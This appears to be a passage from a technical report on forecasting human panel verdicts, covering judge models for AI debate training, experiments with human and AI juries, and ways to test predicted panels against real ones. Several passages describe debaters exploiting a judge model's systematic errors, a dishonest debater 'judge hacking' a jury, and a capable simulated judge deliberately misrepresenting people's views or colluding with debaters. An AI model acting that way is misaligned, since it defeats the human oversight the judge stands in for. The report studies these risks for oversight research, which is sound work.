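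Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence if the predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who usually communicate in non-standard English or another language. The votes counted for them in the simulated election might not be the ones they would have cast. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that participants need to be able to trace and challenge how a system represents them. For example, the system could show people their predicted rankings during the discussion and let them correct mistakes before it counts the votes.

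## Forecasting how panels judge AI debates

Training AI systems by debate requires a verdict on every practice debate. If a training run included 100,000 debates and a panel of five people spent five minutes on each, the judging would take almost 42,000 hours, or about 21 years of full-time work for one person. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list limited attention and throughput among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

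In *AI safety via debate*, which proposed the method, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. To check the model, a developer would compare its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

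### From human verdicts to a judge model

The proposal describes a single human judge. With a panel, the steps would be roughly these:

1. The developer writes instructions for the judges. Irving and colleagues suggest "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."
2. Panel members read a sample of debates and vote alone. The developer records each vote, who cast it and, ideally, what that person believed beforehand.
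3. A model learns to predict the votes from the question, the two answers and the transcript.
4. The debaters train against the model. If it predicts that 70% of the panel will side with Alice, Alice scores 0.7 and Bob 0.3.
5. People judge some of the newest debates, and the developer compares their votes with the model's predictions.
6. The developer adds these votes to the training data, retrains the model and repeats the process.

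The model needs the whole transcript because a judge may change sides several times. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Bali seems better because it is warmer, until Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A forecast made halfway through the debate could match the judge's opinion at that point but still get the verdict wrong.

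Whether the model predicts vote shares or majority verdicts matters a lot once a debater is winning easily. Suppose Alice already persuades 90% of the population from which the developer draws five-person panels. Persuading 99% would add nine points to her score if the model predicts vote shares, but less than one point if it predicts her chance of winning a majority. In the second case, she would have little reason to answer the objections of the people she hasn't persuaded.

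Refreshing the model matters because debaters can learn to exploit its mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random judging errors to average out during training, leaving only systematic errors to worry about. A trained model's errors are less likely to average out, because it tends to repeat the same mistake whenever it is given the same argument. Suppose a panel would split evenly on each of 100 arguments, and the model's forecasts are typically off by ten percentage points in either direction. The argument with the highest forecast will be forecast to win about 75% of the votes, although the real panel would split evenly. A debater that searches for high scores will tend to find such arguments.

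Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) observed a decline of this kind with an AI judge, whose verdicts became less reliable as training continued. The researchers compared a single debater, a debater with an opponent, and a longer exchange in which the first debater could reply. Longer exchanges helped a weaker judge more. With the reply, a deliberately weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the standard judge was without it, but its reliability still declined about as fast, from a lower starting point.

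*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, using image classifiers as judges. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell under consultancy as advisers became more capable, but held steady under debate. The two methods worked about equally well when the judge kept learning from the agents' current behaviour, so in that setting updating the judge protected against manipulation about as well as adding an opponent did. Refreshing a model of a human panel might help less, because new human votes would also teach it the panel's mistakes.

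### Who judged the experiments

None of the main debate experiments described here trained its judge on a human panel's verdicts. Irving and colleagues tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with two agents taking turns revealing pixels to a classifier. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The classifier stood in for a limited judge and had not learned to imitate people's judgements.

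Later experiments used real people, general-purpose language models, or both. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people both debated and judged. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used human judges and prompted language models. The human judges chose the wrong answer in 161 of 953 judgements, or 17%. Their accuracy varied less from person to person in debates than in consultancies, so the choice of panel members may matter less when a panel hears both sides.

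*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used only prompted models as judges and examined 24 debates that the strongest judge got wrong. Eleven of the twelve mistakes on logic puzzles came from the judge's own faulty reasoning, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw. On general-knowledge questions, half the mistakes involved ambiguous wording. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy only when the AI judge was capable enough.

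These experiments help show when debate leads an AI judge to the right answer. They don't measure how accurately a model can forecast a human panel, and the 2018 proposal depends on that accuracy.

### Audience votes and debate speeches

Researchers have been forecasting human verdicts on ordinary debates for longer than on AI debates. In an Oxford-style debate, the audience votes before and after, and the side that gains more support wins. Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, found that how the two sides responded to each other's points helped predict the winner. Because the result depends on the change in opinion, a side can win by rising from 20% to 35% even though most of the audience still disagrees with it. A model trained on winners would therefore not learn to predict vote shares.

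Voters' existing beliefs also affect how they judge a debate. *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (Durmus and Cardie, 2018) studied votes on an online debate site and found that readers' political and religious views had more influence on whether a debater persuaded them than the debater's language did. A judge model given only the transcript would not account for these views, and would probably do worst on a panel whose beliefs differ from those of the people behind its training data. Datasets of human debates also rarely include the dialogue, the evidence and the outcome together, which makes it hard to learn how changing one part of a debate would change the vote.

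*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people as judges of more than 600 debate speeches. Larger models came close to individual people's ratings in some respects, but their overall pattern of judgement differed substantially. A model could therefore agree with individual raters fairly often and still predict the wrong distribution of votes for a panel.

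### An experiment with 507 human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on panels in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. Each subject also had a general pair. For example, participants first said whether humans had developed supersonic aircraft, then whether the US government in the 1970s had banned supersonic passenger flights or had funded exploratory research and given up.

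The researchers used the general answer to sort participants into those with accurate beliefs about the subject and those with mistaken ones. They kept the two groups roughly equal in size, sometimes by removing participants at random. Participants rated their confidence in the specific answer from 0 to 100. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again.

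About 690 people took part, and the researchers kept 507 responses, although the group sizes in the results add up to 493. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Method | What was scored | Before | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 people | 51.3 | 48.8 | |
| Debate, single judge | 92 people | 41.3 | 57.6 | |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 89 people | 50.6 | 58.4 | |
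| Majority vote of three | 72 panels | 43.1 | 62.5 | |
| Confidence-weighted vote of three | The same 72 panels | 45.8 | 65.3 | |
| Discussion among people | 127 people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 people | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |

For consultancy, "after debate" means after questioning the adviser. The gains for single judges and for both kinds of voting were statistically significant (p = 0.028 for each). Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 without making them more accurate.

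After running their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped participants from three of them into three-person voting panels. The members of each panel had read the same debate but never met as a group. A confidence-weighted vote adds up the members' confidence scores on each side, so one person who is 90% confident outweighs two who are 40% and 45% confident on the other side. Of the 72 panels, 47 were right under this rule and 45 under a simple majority, a difference too small to show that weighting helps.

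Carro and colleagues report no direct test of human panels against single judges. The weighted panels' final accuracy was 7.7 percentage points higher than that of the 92 single judges, but with samples this small, the true difference could plausibly range from about 7 points in favour of single judges to 23 in favour of panels. Some people may also be counted in both groups. Across all three experiments that supplied panel members, individuals were right 58.6% of the time after the debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, by the arithmetic behind the Condorcet theorem, and the majority panels' accuracy was almost exactly that. Voting may have helped by a few points, but the experiment is too small to confirm it.

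Discussing the debate did not noticeably help people reach the right answer. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Six people switched to the right answer, seven switched away, and average confidence rose from 66 to 71. For discussions this short, a forecast of people's votes before they talk would be nearly as good as a forecast of their final votes, since 114 of the 127 people gave the same answer both times. Members of trial juries that must reach agreement are likely to change their minds more often.

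More confident answers were still correct more often. In a pooled sample of human judges, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 85. Only about 28% of answers met that threshold, so a developer who relied on them would need another way to settle the remaining debates.

### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also ran the debates past AI judges, both alone and in panels of three or seven. To imitate the human sample, they told each AI judge to hold either an accurate or a mistaken general belief. These are the results for panels made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4:

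| Decision method | Members | Correct before debate | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 3 | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| Majority vote | 7 | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 3 | 52.5% | 55.3% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 7 | 63.1% | 62.1% |
| Discussion until agreement | 3 | 50.8% | 44.0% |

None of these methods significantly improved group accuracy, although each row is based on nearly 400 panels. Requiring agreement reduced accuracy because minority judges often gave in. In panels that had to agree, 54% of minority judges changed their answer during the discussion, compared with 5% of majority judges.

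Mixed panels, which combined different models and gave them different personas, did better in discussion. With seven members, individual judges' accuracy rose from 58.3% after the debate to 64.3% after the discussion (p = 0.006). But these judges had started at 61.3%, so half of the rise made up for what they had lost during the debate. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so it is unclear what caused the gain. They also did not try voting with mixed panels, so it is unclear whether the gain would carry over to votes.

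For anyone hoping to forecast human verdicts with a prompted model, the judges who started with a mistaken belief are the most informative:

| Judges with a mistaken general belief | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
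| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |

Two of the five models moved in the opposite direction from people, and none moved as far towards the truth as people did. The instructions may explain part of this, since they told the models to keep to an assigned point of view but revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. The human figure comes from only 45 people, but a forecast based on these prompted judges would have badly underestimated how often people correct a mistaken belief.

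Smaller open models were also sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, with no assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. A developer who builds a judge model on a small language model should check its forecasts with the arguments in both orders, because the debaters' scores could otherwise depend more on speaking order than on the content of the arguments.

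### Whether a diverse jury is harder to exploit

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors by judges could let a dishonest debater win, and argues that diverse juries could reduce the risk. It also warns that a larger jury won't help if its members share a bias.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose each judge would accept 20% of the false arguments a debater might use. The table gives the share that a majority would accept:

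| Jury size | Judges err independently | Half of each judge's errors are common to all | All errors are common to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| 7 | 3% | 10% | 20% |

In the middle column, one false argument in ten fools everybody, so no jury of any size can get below 10%.

These percentages apply to an argument picked at random, whereas a trained debater chooses its arguments. If it can choose among ten arguments and knows how the judges would react to each, it has an 89% chance of finding one that fools a single judge and a 29% chance of finding one that fools an independent jury of seven. With 100 arguments, its chance against the jury rises to 97%. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for statements chosen in advance, so their experiment measures average performance rather than how well judges would resist a debater looking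 for their weaknesses.

AI judges come close to the worst column when they are copies of one model. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries on comparisons of chatbot answers. The correlation between jurors' errors was at least 0.94 for juries of Qwen3 models on one benchmark, so seven votes gave little more information than one. For MiniMax juries it was about 0.7. Errors were still correlated in juries that mixed model families, as they were among the nine AI judges described earlier.

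In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, inattention contributed to 38% of human judges' mistaken verdicts in debates and a false intuition to 29%, with some mistakes having several causes. Different people are unlikely to overlook the same sentence, so adding judges should help with inattention. But a false intuition may be widespread, in which case adding judges won't correct it. Presentation also sways human judges, and reliance on superficial behaviour contributed to 13% of the same mistaken verdicts.

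In Carro and colleagues' study, the accuracy of three-person human panels depended heavily on what their members believed at the start. Where most members started with an accurate general belief, the majority vote was right in 67% of panels before the debate and 83% after it. Where most started with a mistaken one, it was right in 19% before and only 42% after. The choice of panel members affected accuracy far more than weighting the votes by confidence did.

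Diversity helps to the extent that panel members make different mistakes. Demographic variety may not achieve this if everyone has learned the same false fact. Another possible remedy is to change the debate itself. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claim that people tend to misjudge, as well as finding the right number and type of judges. The UK AI Security Institute's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also looks for partial fixes in the design of the debate.

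### When a correct forecast rewards the wrong answer

A judge model that forecasts a panel perfectly will still reward false answers whenever the panel does. Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side usually wins.

Among Carro and colleagues' 92 single judges, knowing what people already believed was more useful for predicting their verdicts than knowing the right answer. After the debate, 69 judges gave the same answer as before. A forecaster who predicted that nobody would change their mind would therefore have been right for 75% of the verdicts, compared with 57.6% for one who knew the right answer and predicted that everyone would choose it.

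The composition of the panel can determine which debater earns the higher score. Among judges with an accurate general belief, 70% chose the true statement after the debate, compared with 44% of those with a mistaken one. A model that perfectly predicted each group's vote share would therefore give the honest debater 0.70 with the first group but only 0.44 with the second, less than its opponent. The study's equal split between the groups was artificial. If 80% of the public held the accurate belief, and each group voted as it did in the study, the honest debater's expected share would be 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.44 ≈ 0.65.

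Buhl and colleagues' argument for the safety of a debate-trained system requires a limit on how far human judgement systematically departs from the truth, and a separate limit on how far the simulated judge departs from human judgement. The human judgement can be an average over several people. They suggest testing people with trial debates, including some in fields such as mathematics where the answers are known, though good results there may not carry over to questions nobody can check. Their main worry about the simulated judge is that a capable model might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

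A model's errors in predicting a panel can add to the panel's own errors. If a model matches the panel's verdict on 90% of two-answer questions, and the panel is right on 80%, the model could be right on as few as 70%, if every mismatch fell on a question the panel had answered correctly, or as many as 90%, if every mismatch corrected one of the panel's mistakes. If the mismatches were unrelated to the panel's mistakes, the model would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%.

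Buhl and colleagues limit their case to technical questions about AI research and exclude value judgements. On a question of value, there may be no correct answer independent of the panel's judgement, and the developer wants to predict that judgement for its own sake. A debate about whether a chatbot should give blunt advice might combine a factual dispute about the effects of such advice with a disagreement about what matters. A judge model trained only on the final votes would learn to predict a single number that doesn't separate the two.

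## Checking predicted panels against real ones

Developers can find out how far a predicted panel differs from real people only by asking real people about the same items. The comparison is easy to get wrong. A model can look accurate because the test uses raters from its training data, because most of the test items are easy, or because the score measures something other than what the developer needs.

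### A test procedure

The first step is to write down the target: one person's vote, a vote share, or the verdict of a panel of a stated size under a stated rule. This choice can change which of two models scores better. Suppose seven of ten people rate a comment 0 on the 0–4 toxicity scale and the other three rate it 4. One model predicts 0 for everybody and another predicts 1.2. Against the individual ratings, the first model is off by 1.2 on average and the second by 1.68. Against the panel's mean of 1.2, the first model is off by 1.2 and the second is exactly right.

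Next, the developer decides what to keep out of the training data:

| Held out | What the test measures |
|---|---|
| Items | How well the model predicts familiar people's judgements of new material |
| Raters | How well it predicts people who supplied no training data |
| Whole panels | How well it predicts the result when new people judge new items under the panel's real rules |

Many studies hold out only items. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, held out texts on five datasets, but between 40% and 92% of the raters appeared in both training and test data. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) adds a test in which each person appears in only one part of the data, though the same posts can appear in several. The two kinds of test can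 produce very different results. When Orlikowski and colleagues tested new raters, the large benefit from identification numbers disappeared. Xu and Jurgens conclude in their survey that models that share some information between raters can generalise to new people, and only a test with held-out raters can confirm this for a particular model. If the model needs past labels, the developer can collect ten from each new person, fit the model to them, and test it on that person's other judgements.

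Holding out whole panels matters most when the members talk to each other, but the usual substitutes for real juries leave out the discussion. *Demonstrative Evidence and the Use of Algorithms in Jury Trials* (2023) points out that people in online jury studies cannot deliberate and may not represent eligible jurors, but that privacy, cost and access make research on actual jury pools nearly impossible.

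A panel that meets may also be inconsistent. *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) describes an experiment to measure this. The researchers changed the pseudonyms that jurors saw, so that the same jury could judge a similar case again without its members realising they had worked together before. A developer could use the same design to find the limit on any forecast's accuracy. If panels repeated their own verdicts 80% of the time, the best possible forecast would match at most about 89% of verdicts.

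The results should also be compared with simple baselines, such as always predicting the most common verdict, giving every rater the same prediction for an item, or predicting each rater's usual score. Xu, Derricks and colleagues included a model that received only the identities of the rater and the item, not the text. Because the test items were new, it could learn little beyond how strict each rater was. It was usually the worst model they tried, but it still beat a fine-tuned Llama model at predicting ratings of conversations between doctors and patients.

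When two models score similarly, the developer has to allow for chance in which raters took part. Pandita and colleagues simulated a comparison of two models on the DICES safety data, using 5,000 judgements and scoring each model against the raters' most common label. The p-value was 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation, but 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgements together across conversations. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the models were equally good, so drawing raters separately made the evidence look stronger than it was.

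Finally, the developer repeats the test with newly recruited people. Raters from one source may share habits that others lack. Resnick and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms which do well against labels from Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, can do worse against labels from other groups.

### Jury learning's ten-person panels

Gordon and colleagues ran the main published test of a predicted panel. Most comments in the toxicity data had five raters, but 550 test comments had ten, and the researchers treated each set of ten raters as a panel. They averaged the ten real ratings to get the observed verdict, and the model's predictions for the same ten people to get the predicted verdict. The mean absolute error was 0.27 on the 0–4 scale, compared with 0.41 for a standard model with no information about the raters.

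Much of that advantage comes from knowing who is on the panel. The standard model was off by 0.90 on average when predicting individual ratings. If most of that reflects differences between people, even a model that predicted the whole population's average rating of every comment perfectly would miss the average of ten random people by roughly 0.90/√10, or 0.28. Jury learning can do better because it uses information about whether those ten people are likely to be strict or lenient. Fleisig and colleagues found a similar gap on the same data, with an error of 0.41 for a model given information about the raters and 0.49 for one without it, which they called "unsurprising" for the same reason. A developer forecasting a panel before choosing its members will not have this advantage.

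The test has other limits:

- The raters had supplied training data, so it doesn't show how well the model predicts newcomers.
- The ten people never met, so it doesn't show what they would have decided after a discussion.
- The verdict was a mean rating. The researchers didn't report how often the predicted and real panels fell on the same side of the line between toxic and non-toxic, which is what a moderator needs to know.
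- The system normally reports the median result of 100 sampled panels, but this test used the mean for ten particular people.

The figures also suggest that adding members would reduce the error only up to a point. If the model's errors for different people were independent, averaging ten of them would cut the individual error of 0.61 to about 0.61/√10, or 0.19. The observed 0.27 is consistent with a correlation of about 0.1 between errors on the same comment. At that correlation, the error would level off at about 0.20 however large the panel became. The estimate is rough, since the 550 comments may differ from the rest of the test set.

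Xu, Derricks and colleagues later rebuilt jury learning with a newer text encoder and compared it with their own model. The rebuilt version was often among the second-best systems, but it did "much worse" on the toxicity data, on which Gordon and colleagues had developed jury learning. This may be partly because only 40% of raters overlapped between training and test, and the researchers gave every new rater the same default vector. When they averaged the predictions for each comment, their own model did about as well as the other leading systems on the toxicity data. A large difference in how well systems predict individuals may therefore matter little to someone who only needs the average.

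### Scoring against one rater at a time

Resnick and colleagues distinguish two uses of human labels. An evaluation panel provides the labels that a developer scores the model against. The developer also scores a benchmark panel, a human alternative to the model, against the same labels.

Developers often combine the evaluation panel's labels by majority vote and count how often the model matches the result. Resnick and colleagues argue that they should usually score the model against one rater at a time instead. Their proof uses a simple case. Suppose 60% of people would say that each post breaks the rules, and a model always outputs "violation". For any post, the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the model is 60%, so

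expected score against one rater = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60

Against the majority of three raters, the expected score is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If 60% of people agree with each of a model's decisions, the model will match the majority of a randomly chosen five-person panel 68% of the time, and of a 101-person panel 98% of the time. Its score approaches 100% as the panel grows, even though its output hasn't changed and 40% of people still disagree with each decision. Comparing each decision with a single randomly chosen rater gives 60% on average, because the chance that this rater agrees with the model equals the share of people who do.

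Majority votes can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose 90% of people see a violation in 35% of the posts, and 30% of people see one in the rest. One model always outputs "violation" and the other always outputs "no violation":

| Evaluation panel | Always "violation" | Always "no violation" |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 51% | 49% |
| Majority of three | 48% | 52% |
| Majority of five | 45% | 55% |

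The first model agrees with individual people slightly more often, but the second scores higher when the developer compares each model with the majority vote. On the less clear posts, 30% of people agree with the first model, but the majority vote leaves out their answers.

Extra raters are still useful because the developer can score the model against each one separately and average the scores, which reduces random variation without changing the expected result.

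Careless answers complicate this, as Resnick and colleagues acknowledge, because a label may not reflect what the rater thinks. If each rater randomly clicks the wrong one of two buttons 5% of the time, a model that agrees with what 80% of people think will score 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%. Errors of this kind lower the scores of good models without changing their order, but errors that are more common on some items than others could change the order.

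### Satisfying people or forecasting a decision

Scoring a model against individuals makes sense when the model is meant to satisfy people. If 60% of users like a chatbot's answer, the other 40% still have to read it, and a score of 98% would not reflect their dissatisfaction.

Testing against single raters is wrong for a model that forecasts a binding panel decision. Suppose a platform has promised to follow the majority of a five-person appeals panel. If 60% of people consider a post a violation, the panel will find a violation 68% of the time, so the right forecast is 0.68. Under a proper scoring rule, testing against single raters would favour a model that outputs 0.60. The developer should collect verdicts from real panels of five, chosen in the same way as the appeals panel and voting under the same rule. In the table above, the model that always outputs "no violation" forecasts three-person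 panels better, although it satisfies fewer people.

When a question has a right answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring the model against that answer, even if the developer can obtain it for only some items. Human labels can be a poor substitute, because a model can match them closely by repeating the raters' mistakes.

Even for such questions, scoring against individuals may make sense if some mistakes are worse than others. A hospital may face more legal risk from missing a tumour that 90% of radiologists would have caught than one that 60% would have, even though either miss harms the patient equally. A score averaged over individual radiologists penalises the first mistake more.

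### Rater equivalence

A score such as 80% is hard to interpret if people often disagree with each other. Resnick and colleagues therefore measure a model by its rater equivalence, the smallest number of human raters whose combined judgement scores as well as the model. The developer can calculate it from a dataset with several labels per item:

1. For each item, choose one rater at random and set that label aside as the target.
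2. Choose k of the other raters and turn their labels into a forecast of the target.
3. Score this forecast and the model's forecast against the target, and average both scores over all items.
4. Repeat with many random choices of raters, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
5. Find the value of k at which the people's average score equals the model's.

The people's scores for different numbers of raters, k, form a power curve. Straight lines join the points at whole numbers, so the curve also covers fractional numbers of raters. For example, 1.5 raters means asking two people about half of the items and one person about the rest.

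Take the earlier example in which half of the items have a 90% vote share for A and the other half have 30%. Without any votes, the best forecast for every item is the overall rate, 0.6, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. (Lower is better.) As calculated earlier, one vote for A raises the chance that the next person will vote for A to 0.75. A vote for B lowers it to 0.375. Since 60% of first votes are for A, the expected score with one rater is

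0.6 × (0.75 × 0.25) + 0.4 × (0.375 × 0.625) = 0.206

With two raters it is 0.189. A model that scores 0.20 is about a third of the way from the one-rater figure to the two-rater figure, so its rater equivalence is about 1.4.

In practice, nobody knows the true vote shares, so Resnick and colleagues' method, the Anonymous Bayesian Combiner, learns its forecasts from the other items in the dataset. If 90% of the items with two positive labels and one negative label received a positive label next, it forecasts 0.9 for a new item with the same three labels. Resnick and colleagues proved that with enough items, no other way of combining anonymous labels gets a better expected score under a proper scoring rule.

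### Why weak combining flatters the model

A poor way of combining the human votes makes people look worse and so makes the model look better. An obvious method is to use the raw share of votes as the forecast, so that a single vote for A becomes a forecast of 100%. This is what happens to the Brier scores in the example:

| Raters | Raw share of votes | Best forecast from the same votes |
|---|---|---|
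| 1 | 0.300 | 0.206 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.179 |

If the raw share of votes is used as the forecast, a forecast from one person's vote is worse than one made with no votes, because it is far too confident. Using the raw share also makes the model that scored 0.20 appear to be worth three raters instead of 1.4.

The developer must also score people and the model against the same labels. It would be misleading to compare the model's agreement with a majority vote to one person's agreement with another. Majority votes contain less random variation than individual votes, so they are easier to match.

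### Three case studies

Resnick and colleagues calculated the rater equivalence of three existing systems, using their combiner and the logarithmic score:

| System | What it predicts | Rater equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's classifier, calibrated | Whether a rater will call a Wikipedia comment a personal attack | 7.63 |
| CredBank's classifier | Whether a rater will call a news event "certainly accurate" | 0.48 |
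| Reddit's net upvotes | Which of two images a person will prefer | 2.39 |

The personal-attack data had 10 to 20 labels per comment. The classifier was worth 7.63 raters after the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often raters saw an attack, but only 4.24 before the adjustment. Both estimates are uncertain because the power curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the score changes them by several raters. The classifier's developers had reported that it beat groups of three but lost to groups of five. They scored it against the majority of ten people, on a sample that contained more comments from blocked users.

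The news classifier gave almost no useful information. Raters chose "certainly accurate" 79.7% of the time overall, 83.1% of the time for events the classifier put in its most credible category, and 77.7% of the time for events in its least credible category. Someone could do as well by asking one person about 48% of the events and guessing the overall rate for the others.

The Reddit result is more surprising, since most of the images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. People preferred the left-hand image 57.8% of the time when it had more net upvotes, and 42.8% of the time when it had fewer. Three people's choices between two images would predict the next person's choice better than all those votes did. The method of combining labels made a large difference here, because with raw vote shares instead of the better combiner, the same upvotes appeared equivalent to 11.41 raters.

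A model can have a high rater equivalence and still predict individuals poorly if people disagree so much that one vote is little help in predicting the next. The measure also averages over everyone, so Resnick and colleagues recommend calculating it separately for groups that may judge differently. They suggest that jury learning's rater models could in principle fill the gap when a group has supplied few labels. That would be circular in a test of a predicted panel, because the labels have to come from people.

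### Error from the real panel's size

Part of the gap between a predicted vote share and an observed one comes from the small number of people who voted. Suppose 60% of a population prefers A, and a model correctly predicts 0.60. The variance formula given earlier puts the standard error for ten random people at about 0.15. These are the chances of each result:

| Votes for A out of ten | Probability |
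|---|---|
| 0–4 | 17% |
| 5 | 20% |
| 6 | 25% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 8–10 | 17% |

The perfect forecast has a mean absolute error of 0.12. It also appears to pick the wrong winner 17% of the time, and the panel ties another 20%. No model could avoid these errors, but a developer who didn't know this might spend months trying to remove them.

With squared errors, the developer can subtract the panel's share of the blame. If a model's mean squared error on such items is 0.050, the panel accounts for 0.6 × 0.4 / 10 = 0.024 on average. That leaves 0.026, so the model is typically off by about 0.16, not the 0.22 that the raw figure suggests. When the true share is unknown, the developer can estimate the panel's part from the observed share s and the number of raters m:

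s(1 − s) / (m − 1)

Small samples tend to look slightly less divided than the population, and dividing by m − 1 instead of m corrects for this. The developer averages this quantity over all items and subtracts it from the mean squared error. But the subtraction applies only to a forecast of the population's vote share. A model that predicts ten named people can beat this limit, as jury learning did, because it can learn how those ten differ from everyone else.

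Correlations have a similar limit. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) studied ratings of how safe a street looks in a photograph. The researchers estimated the reliability of the average ratings by randomly splitting each photograph's raters into two halves, correlating the halves' averages, and adjusting for the smaller groups. A single rating had a reliability of 0.138, meaning that about 14% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between photographs. The highest correlation a model could achieve was therefore 0.366 with one rating per photograph, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. A correlation of 0.35 would be close to the maximum with one rating per photograph but far below it with twenty.

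Using experts doesn't remove this limit. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI answers about mental health. The reliability of their average rating ranged from 0.22 to 0.56, depending on the quality being rated, and they disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes. The researchers attributed the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, not random error. Adding experts would make the average steadier, but the developer would still have to decide how many to include from each framework.

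### Errors by group and on divisive items

Results by group show whether a model fails on the people a panel is meant to include. Fleisig and colleagues' best model predicted individual ratings almost as well for members of the group a comment targeted as for raters in general. But its error in predicting average ratings was 0.41 for all raters and 0.59 for the targeted group. Part of this difference is due to small samples, because usually only some of a comment's five raters belonged to the targeted group.

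Group errors should also be consistent with the overall error. Fleisig and colleagues report errors above 1.24 for liberal and politically independent raters. Other work on the same dataset shows that these groups supplied a large share of the raters, so their errors are hard to reconcile with the model's overall error of 0.69 for individual ratings. A developer can catch problems like this by multiplying each group's error by its share of the ratings, adding up the results, and comparing the sum with the overall error. This check works only if the groups don't overlap and together include every rater.

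The developer should report results for divisive items separately, because easy items can dominate a random sample. One group of raters should identify the divisive items, and another should supply the labels for scoring. If 80% of a population agrees about a post, a panel of ten will occasionally split 5–5 by chance. Using that split both to label the post divisive and to score the model would penalise a model that correctly predicted 80% agreement.

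### A worked report

Suppose a company has a model that predicts what share of people would call a post abusive. It wants to forecast the majority verdict of eleven people, so it predicts a verdict of "abusive" when the share is above one half. To test the model, the company chooses 500 new posts and recruits people who supplied no training data. It uses ten people's judgements of each post to class 400 posts as clear and 100 as divisive. Eleven other people give the verdict on each post.

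The table includes two baselines and the results a perfect forecast of the population's vote share would get. The figures are for a simplified population that splits 95/5 on every clear post and 60/40 on every divisive one.

| | All 500 posts | 400 clear posts | 100 divisive posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts matched** | | | |
| Model | 89% | 98% | 55% |
| Always "not abusive" | 75% | 80% | 55% |
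| Perfect forecast | 95% | 100% | 75% |
| **Mean absolute error in vote share** | | | |
| Model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Always the average share, 28% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Perfect forecast | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The model's results in the first column look good. It matches 89% of verdicts, where a perfect forecast would match 95%, and its vote-share error is less than half the baseline's. It is close to perfect on clear posts.

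On divisive posts, the model matches no more verdicts than a rule that always outputs "not abusive". Its vote-share error is worse than that of predicting 28% every time, because it makes confident forecasts on posts that split people nearly evenly. The panels' small size explains only part of the error, since a perfect forecast would still have an error of 0.12 and the model's is 0.31.

The company then looks at who disagreed with the model on the divisive posts:

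| | Average share calling the post abusive |
|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 30% |
| All raters | 48% |
| Raters in the group the post insulted | 72% |
| Other raters | 40% |

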